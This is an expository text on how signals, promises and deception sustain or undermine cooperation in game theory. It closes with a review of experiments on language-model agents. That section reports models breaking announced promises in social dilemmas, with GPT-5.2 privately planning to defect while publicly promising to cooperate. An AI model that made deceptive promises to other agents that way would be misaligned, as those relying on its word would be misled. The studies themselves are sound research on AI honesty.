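Leaders always earn at least 2 more than helpers, so under the replicator dynamics the number of helpers per leader falls by at least two-fifths in every generation, however common helpers are at the start. As helpers disappear, the leader's payoff falls to 3, which is what tit-for-tat earns. Leaders exploit helpers much as mimics exploit handshakers, except that the helpers' designers intended this.

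The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exploiters in nature and society sustain their helpers by giving something back. With the present payoffs, a leader and a helper together score 5 in each round and two cooperators score 6, so no division of the 5 could leave both as well off as cooperation would. Exploitation helps a team only if the team's goal is to raise its best member's score or to keep outsiders' scores down.

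Teams without a leader should therefore last longer. Slany and Kienreich compare two kinds, both of whose members cooperate with their own team. "Democracies at war" defect against everybody else, while "democracies at peace" play a good individual strategy such as tit-for-tat against them. When the two kinds compete, members of the democracy at war score higher only if they make up more than half of the whole population. A small team does better at peace because it earns 3 points rather than 1 from every outsider who reciprocates.

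When there is no noise, a peaceful team in a population of tit-for-tat players gains nothing from its code, because all players earn 3 from each other. The code becomes worth using when noise is common, since team-mates then earn 2.89 from each other while tit-for-tat players' scores fall towards 2.25.

Noise can also help teams that have a leader. In Southampton's noisy tournaments with four helpers, the helpers averaged about 2.29 and the best outsider 2.22. The helpers gained more from each other than they lost to the one leader. Rogers and colleagues then ran an "ecological" version, in which higher-scoring programs left more copies until one program had taken over. A member of the team won 94% of these contests when the team began with a leader and four helpers, and 61% when it began with a leader and one helper.

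That result shows that a team can take over, but not that leaders and helpers can coexist, because each contest ended with copies of a single program. It also leaves out mimics. In the competitions, an outsider met the leader only once and had little chance of learning its code. In a population with mutation, a helper's descendant could acquire the leader's code and exploit its relatives. This could not happen in the contests, because no new programs were added after the start.

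### Cooperating first to show patience

Any program that knows a team's code can play it, and a mimic loses no more by playing the coded moves than a genuine member does. Moves can be more convincing when some players lose more by making them than others do. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study players who have not agreed on a code and who differ in patience. A patient player values each round's payoff at δ times that of the round before, with δ between 0 and 1. An impatient player cares only about the present round and always defects. Neither player knows the other's type.

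Two players who know that they are both patient can cooperate by threatening to defect forever after a single defection. Cooperating is then worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). With these payoffs, the threat deters defection when δ is above 0.5.

In the simplest equilibrium, patient players cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating if both did so. If either defected, both defect from then on. Players can tell from the first move who is patient, because an impatient player doesn't value the later rewards that would make cooperating worthwhile. A patient player will risk cooperating if the other player is patient with probability at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). When δ is 0.9, that is only about 6%.

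Harrington and Zhao are more interested in why cooperation is often slow to start. Their example is two petrol stations on the same road. Each manager would like both to charge more, but the first to raise the price loses customers until the other follows, so each would rather wait. In the corresponding equilibrium, a patient player who has seen only mutual defection cooperates with some probability q below one. Once either player cooperates, any patient player cooperates from the next round on.

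Each round of mutual defection makes both players more pessimistic. If α is the probability that the other player is patient and q is the probability that a patient player cooperates in a given round, another defection lowers α to α(1 − q)/(1 − αq). For patient players with δ = 0.9, this belief falls towards 10% without ever reaching it, and q falls towards zero. They always keep some chance of cooperating, but q can shrink so fast that they may never start.

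The formula gives the size of this risk. Each time the other player defects, the odds that they are patient are multiplied by 1 − q, the chance that a patient player defects in that round. Suppose both players are patient, and each starts with a 20% belief that the other is, or odds of 0.25. As both keep defecting, the odds fall towards 0.112, so the chance that a given player would defect forever is 0.112/0.25, or about 45%. The chance that both would is about 20%. If they start with a belief of 50%, the chance that both would defect forever is only about 1%.

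The trouble arises because a player who cooperates with a defector earns 0, while defecting would earn 1. If the two payoffs were equal, q would stay constant in the equilibria that Harrington and Zhao can solve exactly, and two patient players would almost surely cooperate eventually. Airlines avoided this loss by announcing future fare increases that they could withdraw before selling any tickets if their rivals did not follow.

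## Signals that are costly or hard to fake

In Harrington and Zhao's model, cooperating first reveals patience because impatient players would lose by doing it. A signal sent before a single game can work the same way if players without the trait it signals would lose too much by sending it. Here, an honest player is one whose conscience or habit leads them to cooperate with anyone they take to be honest and to defect on everyone else. Defectors, including those who mimic honest players, defect on everyone.

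### What the signal must cost

Suppose honest players cooperate with anyone who sends the signal and defect on anyone who doesn't. The table shows what a player earns from an honest partner, excluding the cost of the signal.

| | Without the signal | With the signal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest player | 1 | 3 | R − P = 2 |
| Defector | 1 | 5 | T − P = 4 |

The signal separates the two types if honest players find it worth sending and defectors don't. It must therefore cost honest players less than 2 and defectors more than 4.

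A signal that costs everyone the same cannot separate honest players from mimics, because its cost would have to be both below 2 and above 4. At a cost of 3, honest players would stop sending the signal, while mimics would still come out 1 ahead. Mimics will bear a higher cost because being believed is worth more to them. Sally, the job applicant from the first section, has an easier task because employers pay every applicant they believe the same salary, able or not. A suitable level of education can therefore separate able applicants from less able ones even if its costs to them differ only slightly, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the two costs must differ by more than 2.

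The highest signal cost that honest players can bear and the lowest that deters mimics both fall when honest players are scarce, because defectors defect whatever signal they receive. If a share x of the population is honest, signalling gains an honest player 2x on average and a mimic 4x. When 10% of players are honest, signalling is worthwhile for them only at a cost of 0.2 or less, and a cost just above 0.4 is enough to deter mimics.

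The cost of signalling reduces what honest players gain from cooperating, but the condition sets only an upper limit on that cost, which may be zero. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, make the same point about animals by constructing equilibria with cost-free honest signals for two standard signalling games in which the animals' interests conflict. A signal can therefore be reliable without being wasteful, provided that sending it falsely would be costly.

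A signal that costs everyone the same can still work if honest players have more to gain, for example from a longer relationship. Over three rounds with a partner who stops cooperating after the first defection, an honest player earns 9 instead of the 3 from mutual defection, a gain of 6. A mimic who defects at once earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, a gain of 4, so a signal that costs 5 is worth sending for the honest player but not for this mimic. It doesn't deter a patient mimic, who gains 8 by cooperating twice and defecting in the last round.

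### Generosity as a signal

The signal can also be an act of cooperation. *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001) models a group whose members can each give up some of their own payoff to provide something that benefits all the others, such as meat or help in defending the group. Nobody repays the giver directly, so nobody gives unless there is some other reward.

The reward for giving comes from being chosen as an ally. A share p of the group has high quality, such as strength or foraging skill, which the others cannot observe. Giving lowers a high-quality member's payoff by c and a low-quality member's by a larger amount, c′. Each member then chooses an ally and benefits more from one of high quality. A member gains s for each person who chooses them.

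If only high-quality members give, and everyone chooses at random among the givers, each giver attracts 1/p allies on average and earns s/p. Honest signalling is then an equilibrium when

c < s/p < c′.

With s = 1, c = 2 and c′ = 5, for instance, p must lie between 20% and 50%. If 10% of the group were high-quality, a giver would attract ten allies, which would make giving worthwhile even for low-quality members, at their cost of 5. If 60% were high-quality, a giver would attract fewer than two allies and would not recover the cost of 2.

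Being believed is worth s/p to both types in this model, so mimics don't gain more from it than honest signallers, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. Gintis and colleagues also mention a version with equal signalling costs, which works if alliances are worth enough more to high-quality members. Mimicry also does less harm than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a low-quality member who pretends to be a great hunter still has to bring the meat, and only the ally is disappointed.

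A group in which nobody gives can be just as stable, because its members have no signal to look for. Gintis and colleagues suggest that a group could move from one state to the other by chance, or that giving could begin among relatives. It could also begin with acts that benefit the giver anyway. Once established, giving could undermine itself if quality were inherited, because high-quality members leave more offspring and p could rise above its upper limit. For giving to last, some of those offspring must have low quality, or other forces must keep p down.

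The weakest part of the explanation is the link between signalling and generosity. The equilibrium condition doesn't include the benefit to the group, so brawling or destroying one's own property could serve equally well as signals. Gintis and colleagues reply that people may prefer generous allies, and that a gift often draws a larger audience. Among the Meriam, islanders of the Torres Strait, young hunters provided turtles for feasts that averaged about 175 guests. The Meriam data fit the theory, but for most other food-sharing customs, nobody had yet established whether giving is less of a burden for better hunters.

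### Blushing and the cost of looking closely

Some signs of character are hard to fake because people don't fully control them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. In Frank's model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help with problems that require committing to actions they will later find unattractive. Cooperating with someone who already trusts you is such an action, since defecting would give you a higher payoff. Others may cooperate more with a player whose conscience visibly rules out defection than with one who is free to choose.

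Such signs are rarely perfect, because some honest people look nervous and some liars look calm. The following examples use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, not Frank's own figures. Suppose 90% of honest players and 30% of defectors look calm, and honest players cooperate only with calm-looking partners. If half the players are honest, a calm-looking partner is honest with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. That probability falls to 25% if only one player in ten is honest.

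Honest players average 2.89 against each other, counting occasional misjudgements, and 0.7 against defectors. Defectors average 2.2 against honest players and 1 against each other. Honest players therefore do better than defectors once they exceed about 30% of the population, and they then take over completely. They can keep defectors out as long as fewer than about 47% of defectors look calm.

The outcome changes if finding out a partner's type takes effort. Suppose an inspection always reveals the partner's type correctly but lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.5. Honest players cooperate unless an inspection has shown that their partner is a defector. If a share x of the population is honest, an honest player who always inspects gets 3x + (1 − x) − 0.5 = 0.5 + 2x, while one who never inspects gets 3x.

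- When fewer than 25% are honest, inspection costs more than it brings in. Honest players earn less than the defectors' 1, and they die out.
- When between 25% and 50% are honest, they do best to inspect. Defectors earn only 1, so the honest share grows.
- When more than 50% are honest, they do better to trust everyone and save the cost. Defectors then earn 1 + 4x, and their share grows.

If people change their inspection habits faster than dispositions spread, the population settles at 50% honest players and 50% defectors. Three-quarters of the honest players inspect, and everyone averages a payoff of 1.5. Defectors survive partly because honest players inspect less when defectors become rare. With an inspection cost of 0.1, the honest share would settle at 90%. With a cost above 2/3, inspection could not make the honest share grow from any starting level, and defectors would take over.

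Both examples assume a fixed rate at which defectors give themselves away. Experiments can measure how well people spot cooperators today, but that would not explain why better liars have not evolved. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, quote Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson's objection that "a tightening of the lips or flash of the eyes" is itself a product of evolution, as is its connection with the emotion behind it.

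### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Heller and Mohlin therefore let preferences and skill at deception evolve together. Each player has preferences over the game's outcomes, which may differ from the material payoffs, and a level of cognitive sophistication. The lowest level has no cost, and higher levels cost more. The cost could represent the energy a larger brain uses, or other skills that a player neglects while learning to deceive.

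In this model, when two players of different sophistication meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver knows the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about the deceiver's intended move. If deception fails, or if both players are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences. Material payoffs, minus the cost of sophistication, determine which types spread.

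In a population of basic players who are willing to cooperate with cooperators but prefer to defect on defectors, each player earns 3 and an undisguised defector earns 1. A more sophisticated mutant earns 5 when it deceives its partner. When it fails, it can still cooperate and earn 3, provided that its visible preferences don't rule out cooperation. If it succeeds with probability q and its sophistication lowers its payoff by k, it averages 3 + 2q − k. Cooperation is therefore stable only if k/q is at least 2 for every level of sophistication.

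Heller and Mohlin call the smallest ratio of a level's cost to its success rate the effective cost of deception. Deceivers can invade if this ratio is below 2. A level that costs 0.5 and deceives basic players 20% of the time has a ratio of 2.5, so it cannot invade. If its success rate rose to 40%, the ratio would be 1.25 and the deceivers would spread. The threshold is 2 because a successful deceiver earns 5 instead of the 3 it could have earned by cooperating. The threshold in the separation condition is 4 because a mimic in the earlier example earns 5 instead of the 1 it would have earned against a defector.

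Universal defection is unstable even when the cost of deception is low. Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games, a stable population must play the outcome with the highest total payoff, which here is mutual cooperation. Otherwise mutants could cooperate with each other and copy the most sophisticated residents when they meet anyone else, as in Robson's secret handshake. When the effective cost of deception is below 2, the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population by their definition.

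Heller and Mohlin stress that this conclusion depends critically on the assumption that equally sophisticated players see each other's preferences perfectly. If skilled liars could also fool one another, they could not form the handshake that undermines defection. However, deception in the model is stronger than most real lies, which favours the deceivers. They conjecture that cooperation would remain stable if successful deception were less powerful.

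### Signals that lose their value

In all these models, a signal is reliable only if the players who send it honestly differ in some way from those who might fake it. Abolhasani and colleagues study costly signals that reveal no hidden quality. They extended an earlier model by one of the team, in which a player's move could depend on both players' signals. In the new version, a player's move depends only on the other player's signal.

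Their mixed population has 1,800 players and 100 signals. Each signal has a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5, the same for everyone who sends it. A player inherits a tendency to send some signals more often than others and a rule for whether to cooperate after each signal. In every generation, players meet in random pairs, play once and reproduce according to their payoffs, with occasional mutations in signals and rules.

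Signals here rise and fall much as free signals did in the earlier evolving populations. Cooperating with the senders of a rare signal barely lowers a player's payoff, because players seldom meet them, so rules that prescribe it can accumulate by chance. The senders then receive cooperation and the signal spreads, but defectors start to send it too. Rules that prescribe defection against its senders take over, and the population moves on to other signals.

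The cost is far too low to separate honest players from mimics. A sender who defects gains 4 whenever the partner cooperates instead of defecting, so even the most costly signal recoups its cost if it raises the chance of cooperation by 12.5 percentage points. For a sender who cooperates, the figure is about 17 points. Abolhasani and colleagues found that the signals' frequencies followed their net payoffs (cooperation received minus cost) more closely than their costs alone. The model thus explains how costly signals can survive, but it gives little reason to think that their cost sustains cooperation, because free signals go through a similar cycle.

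The same process had different results in three games. One was the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. Abolhasani and colleagues also placed the players on a 40 × 40 grid, where each played four neighbours and offspring stayed close to their parents.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Mixed population | Grid |
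|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Partial cooperation, and most often only one of the two players cooperates | More mutual cooperation, less mutual defection |
| Snowdrift | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Much the same as in the prisoner's dilemma | More mutual cooperation, less mutual defection |
| Stag hunt | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Nearly complete cooperation | Nearly complete cooperation |

When only one player cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs average 2.5, closer to the 3 of mutual cooperation than to the 1 of mutual defection. But the average hides a good deal of exploitation, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare in the mixed population.

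On the grid, neighbours tend to treat the same signals as signs of a cooperative partner, and outsiders are less likely to send them. The improvement in the snowdrift game is notable because a grid often reduces cooperation there when players have no signals. In the stag hunt, senders have no reason to exploit cooperation, so the population settles on a few signals that take little from the sender's payoff instead of continually replacing them.

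A simpler calculation explains part of the difference between the games. Suppose there is no connection between the signals players send and the way they respond to others. If a randomly chosen player meets cooperation with probability X, cooperating instead of defecting changes a player's payoff by (R − T)X + (S − P)(1 − X). With the payoffs in the table, this comes to

- −(1 + X) in the prisoner's dilemma, the same loss as in the first section
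- 1 − 3X in the snowdrift game, where cooperation pays until X reaches one third
- 3X − 1 in the stag hunt, where cooperation pays once X exceeds one third.

The calculation predicts partial cooperation in the snowdrift game and can produce nearly full cooperation in the stag hunt, as in the simulations. In the prisoner's dilemma, it wrongly predicts that cooperation disappears, so something must protect players who cooperate with rare signals, at least for a while.

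Abolhasani and colleagues modelled this protection as a bonus for cooperating with a signal, and made the bonus shrink as the signal became common. Partial cooperation then returned. But they chose the size of the bonus separately for each game, and in the prisoner's dilemma it was 1.4 for a very rare signal. That exceeds the loss of 1 + X whenever X is below 40%, so cooperation was almost certain to reappear. They present the bonus as a test of whether temporary protection would be enough, and leave deriving it from the players' actual rules to later work.

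The two kinds of theory also imply different things about real signals. If cost keeps a signal honest, the signal should track a lasting difference between people, such as hunting skill, and remain informative after others notice it. If a signal works only because people currently respond to it with cooperation, as a badge or a style of speech might, it should lose its value once enough people copy it. Its cost also need not reflect the sender's quality. Abolhasani and colleagues note that testing this directly would require following such markers over time.

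## Promises before play: experiments with people and language models

People cooperate far more in a prisoner's dilemma after they have talked, even though free messages should make no difference to a single game between players who care only about their own payoffs. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled more than 100 experiments from 1958 to 1992, with over 5,000 participants, on prisoner's dilemmas and similar games for larger groups. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in one-shot games. Talking before each round of a repeated game raised it by about 40 points.

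*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of communication's effect on cooperation and found an average of about one standard deviation, which is large for a social experiment. The effect was stronger for face-to-face discussion (1.21 standard deviations) than for written messages (0.46), and stronger in larger groups.

A written promise commits its author to the same thing as a spoken one, so the promise alone can't explain that gap. Meeting in person may reveal something about a partner's character, or make people care more about what the partner earns. Open discussion also gives people more room than a short note does to explain the game and press others for an answer.

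### How well people predict each other

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, tested whether people can recognise a cooperator. Strangers talked in groups of three for up to 30 minutes and could promise to cooperate. Each person then privately played one prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. Everyone received a single payment that combined their winnings from both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out afterwards who had defected.

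People cooperated in 73.7% of their choices and defected in the other 26.3%. Of those whom a partner expected to cooperate, 80.7% did. Of those whom a partner expected to defect, 56.8% defected, about twice the overall rate. Random guessing would be this accurate in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

There is strong evidence that people can do this, but their skill is modest. The percentages imply that about 76% of all predictions were right, while always predicting cooperation would have been right 74% of the time. They also imply that people predicted cooperation from about 60% of defectors and 89% of cooperators. In the earlier example of calm and nervous faces, honest players could keep defectors out only if fewer than about 47% of defectors passed as cooperators. At the rates in this experiment, a lone defector among honest players would get an average payoff of 3.4, compared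 with 2.9 for the honest players.

People may judge old acquaintances more accurately than strangers. But some of the accuracy may come from what each group discussed rather than from judging character. If one group exchanged firm promises and another hardly discussed the game, members of both could have predicted each other's choices from that alone.

### Dislike of lying, guilt and expectations

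Talking may also change what people want to do. Suppose that breaking a promise to cooperate causes discomfort that lowers the promiser's payoff by L. Defecting then yields 5 − L against a cooperator and 1 − L against a defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 0. If L exceeds 2, someone who has promised does better by cooperating in both cases and doesn't need to trust the partner.

Guilt about betraying a cooperator works differently, because it applies only if the partner cooperates. If it lowers the temptation payoff by g, cooperating is better only when the partner's probability of cooperating is above 1/(g − 1), which is 50% for g = 3. A guilt-prone player therefore needs some reassurance that the partner will cooperate, and the partner's promise can provide it.

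Better-coordinated expectations can be enough in a stag hunt, but they cannot explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma without some such motive.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the dislike of breaking one's word from the dislike of disappointing others. As in the prisoner's dilemma, one person could gain by letting another down, though the game was a different one. Pairs exchanged messages, and the experimenter then gave some of the decision-makers a new partner. These decision-makers knew about the switch and could see what somebody else had promised the new partner, who did not know about the switch.

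People kept their own promises more often than the stranger's, even though their partners' expectations were similar. If they had mainly wanted to avoid disappointing others, they should have kept both equally often. The difference favours a dislike of breaking one's word, though it doesn't exclude some guilt about letting others down.

On the British television programme *Golden Balls*, two contestants talked face to face and then secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed 574 choices, with jackpots averaging over $20,000, and found that 53% of contestants split. Contestants did not seem more likely to split with an opponent who could be expected to split, which counts against expectations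 as the main explanation.

*Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) found that contestants who hinted that they would split, or attached a condition, were less likely to split than those who said outright that they would. A contestant who says only that sharing would be nice can steal without having told a plain lie, so people who dislike lying but intend to steal have a reason to choose such words. All the contestants could talk, however, so the programme can't show how many would have split if they had not been able to talk.

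The payoffs also differed slightly from those of a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating with a defector pays less than defecting too. Here, a player whose opponent stole got nothing either way. In one well-known episode, a contestant called Nick used this difference. He announced that he would certainly steal and promised to share the money after the show. If his opponent believed him, splitting was the only way to get any money. The opponent split, and so did Nick.

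### Language models with assigned promises

Researchers can present the same promise to the same player many times when the player is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. The models played six one-round games in groups of three to five. In every prompt, the researchers told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice.

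On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for the smaller Qwen3 to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers went through all possible announcements, including announcements to defect, so these figures are not rates of broken promises to cooperate.

The game closest to the prisoner's dilemma was the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill. A cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. With three diners, a diner who orders the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only 2 more, so ordering it is better for that diner whatever the others order. Yet each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

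A model that always ordered the expensive dish would break every promise to order cheaply and keep every announcement that it would order the expensive dish. There were 12 cases of each kind, so it would keep its word in exactly 50% of them, as all three GPT-5 models did. The majority of five answers decided each case. From the published percentages, we can calculate how often each model ordered cheaply after each announcement.

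| Model | Ordered cheap after announcing cheap | Ordered cheap after announcing expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano | 0 of 12 each | 0 of 12 each |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Together, the models ordered the cheap option in 23% of cases after promising to do so and in 25% after announcing the opposite, so the promise had no visible effect on average cooperation. The models differed much more from one another, although 12 cases per cell are too few to rely on any single figure.

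In two of the other games, the same rate of broken announcements had opposite meanings. One was a public goods game, in which players put up to 5 tokens in a shared pool. The pool grows by half and everyone gets an equal share, so each player does best to contribute nothing. The other was the weakest-link game, which is related to the stag hunt. Players choose an effort from 0 to 5 and earn three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own, so each does best to match the lowest effort among the others.

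GPT-5 departed from 83% of its announcements in both the public goods game and the weakest-link game. This is five in six, the rate expected of a player that ignores its own announcement and picks the best of six options. In the public goods game, the rate is consistent with GPT-5 contributing nothing, whatever it had announced. In the weakest-link game, it is consistent with GPT-5 believing the other players and matching the lowest effort they had announced. GPT-5 therefore seems to have used the messages when the players' interests were aligned and ignored them when those interests conflicted.

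Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They suggest that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. That doesn't follow, because a dislike of lying might not extend to words someone else supplied.

They also used another model, GPT-5.1, to rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and found that most of it showed little awareness of breaking a promise. But the models playing the game were prompted for only "brief reasoning", so they may have taken the promise into account without mentioning it.

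### Models that make their own promises

A second study dealt with the problem of assigned promises. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds, and ran each condition 20 times. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading any earlier ones, and then chose its move. It then saw everyone's moves and rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings appeared in its next prompt.

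In groups made up of a single model, the diner's dilemma went as follows.

| Model | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 |

GPT-5.2 kept promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Its private plan had already named the expensive dish in nearly every case, so the others' announcements did not cause the switch. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second, because it stopped promising to cooperate while continuing to defect.

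Llama 4 Maverick did the reverse of GPT-5.2, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. This is hard to see as a strategy, since the announcement gives the others no reason to cooperate. The Llama players also gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07, close to the minimum, although they almost always cooperated. A model's rate of broken promises, even planned ones, therefore does not show whether it exploits anyone.

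In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must bear a cost to save the group from a larger loss, GPT-5.2 planned only 4.5% of its departures from what it had announced. In most cases, it had planned to do what it announced but changed its choice after reading the other players' announcements.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the diner's dilemma together, both ordered the expensive dish throughout and earned 2.00 per round. In the first round, both usually announced the cheap dish. By the fourth, they were truthfully announcing the expensive one, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. They gained nothing from believing each other, because they now believed that everyone would defect.

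A single Llama that announced first earned much less than the other four players. It averaged 0.82 against 2.37 when the others were GPT-5.2, and 0.02 against 2.62 when they were Claude. All diners pay the same share, so two diners' payoffs in a round differ only when they order different dishes, and then by 5. Llama therefore ordered the expensive dish 31 percentage points less often than GPT-5.2 did, and 52 points less often than Claude did.

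Shi and colleagues explain this by how the models treat announcements. Llama seems to take the others' promises to order cheaply as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. In line with this, Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing all the other promises. But the explanation doesn't fit every group. When two Llama players joined three GPT-5.2 players, the Llama players came out ahead in the published figures, with 4.38 against about 1.53.

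In repeated play, others can respond to a lie, which gives models a reason to keep their word that they lack in a single round. There is some evidence of this in the public goods game. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 8% in the last. Its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, and the final figure corresponds to a contribution of about 2.1 tokens out of 5. GPT-5.2 became just as honest, but by the last round it was contributing almost nothing.

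Honesty and cooperation also differed in the weakest-link game. Claude players always announced full effort, delivered it and earned the maximum of 5. GPT-5.2 players did what they announced about 85% of the time but earned only 0.62. Truthful messages help in such a game only if the players announce high effort.

### Games with and without messages

Both of these studies always included announcements, so neither can show how the models would have behaved without them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, compared play with and without messages in four small models. Pairs of the same model played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In one condition, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

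In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting alone earned 5, mutual cooperation 3, mutual defection 1 and cooperating alone 0. The stag hunt swapped the first two payoffs, so mutual cooperation earned 5 and defecting alone 3. Each game had six versions, which kept the payoffs the same but described them as a neutral, business, environmental, social, team or international matter. The researchers ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game, version and message condition. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

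| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, silent | Prisoner's dilemma, messages | Stag hunt, silent | Stag hunt, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 91 | 48 | 92 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48 | 76 | 57 | 86 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70 | 80 | 87 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 82 | 91 | 92 |
| Average | 59 | 82 | 71 | 89 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated from 42% to 72%, and the average payoff from 2.34 to 2.74. The silent condition makes it doubtful that this effect is comparable to that of conversation on people, although the two look much alike.

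Without messages, 80% of the Qwen players and 86% of the Granite players in the prisoner's dilemma changed their move after every round. Steady alternation produces a cooperation rate of about 50% whatever the payoffs. Qwen alternated even more regularly in a game where cooperating was always better for the player, so the switching is unlikely to have been a strategic response to the temptation to defect. Messages seem to have interrupted this habit in both models.

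The results for Falcon and Gemma are more informative because these models alternated less. Messages raised their cooperation by about 10 points in the prisoner's dilemma and barely changed it in the stag hunt. In theory, messages should help more in the stag hunt, where, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, they can make cooperation the better choice. But both models already cooperated in nearly 90% of their stag-hunt moves without messages, which left little room for an increase.

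Lorè and colleagues also tested whether the content of a message mattered. They replayed recorded rounds from all their games with altered messages and calculated how likely each model was to switch moves. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. Four irrelevant statements, including one that the sky is blue, reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced expected switching about as much as the real message did.

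However, when the prompt presented the irrelevant statements as the partner's message, all four models became more likely to switch. The models therefore responded to what a partner said as well as to extra text. These tests measure how consistent a player's moves are, so a player who always defects is as consistent as one who always cooperates.

In a further test, the researchers examined Qwen's internal activity during the prisoner's dilemma and identified a pattern that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about the sender's own score. Removing this pattern at a late stage of the model's processing raised switching from 6% to 70%. They did not try removing a random pattern of the same kind, so the effect may not be specific to promises.

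### A stag hunt with liars

A hare hunter in a standard stag hunt gains nothing by lying, so the main danger is a player who lies anyway. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, put such players in a four-player stag hunt. Each player broadcast one word and then chose what to hunt. If all four hunted the stag, each earned 10. Otherwise, hare hunters earned 3 and stag hunters earned nothing.

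The main group of Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played 20 five-round games in each condition. When all four were free to choose, they caught the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then replaced one player with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. This made catching the stag impossible, so the condition tested how the other three responded.

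The models chose stag in 98% of their moves in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, and together averaged 2.42 per round. Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag, and averaged 0.45. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else does so exceeds 30%, and with this script in the group the chance was zero. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen noted the earlier failures but still took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust.

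A less predictable liar, which hunted hare only half the time, posed a harder problem. Hunting stag was then the better choice only if each of the other two players did so with a probability above about 77%, since 0.5 × 0.77² is roughly 0.3. Stag made up 97% of the models' moves in the first round, which justified the risk, but 62% in the second, by which point hare had become the better choice. The group caught the stag in 12% of rounds.

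Replications with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results, though GPT-4o sometimes chose hare before anyone had betrayed it. In one such case, it reasoned that the others might be poorly coordinated because they had capitalised "stag" differently.

### What the prompts may contribute

The people in the laboratory brought their own motives to the game. But in both their studies, Shi and colleagues told the models to maximise their own payoff, as did El Mir and colleagues. A model that breaks a promise may simply be following that instruction. Since the instruction was the same in every condition, these experiments can't show whether the models would keep their word more often without it.

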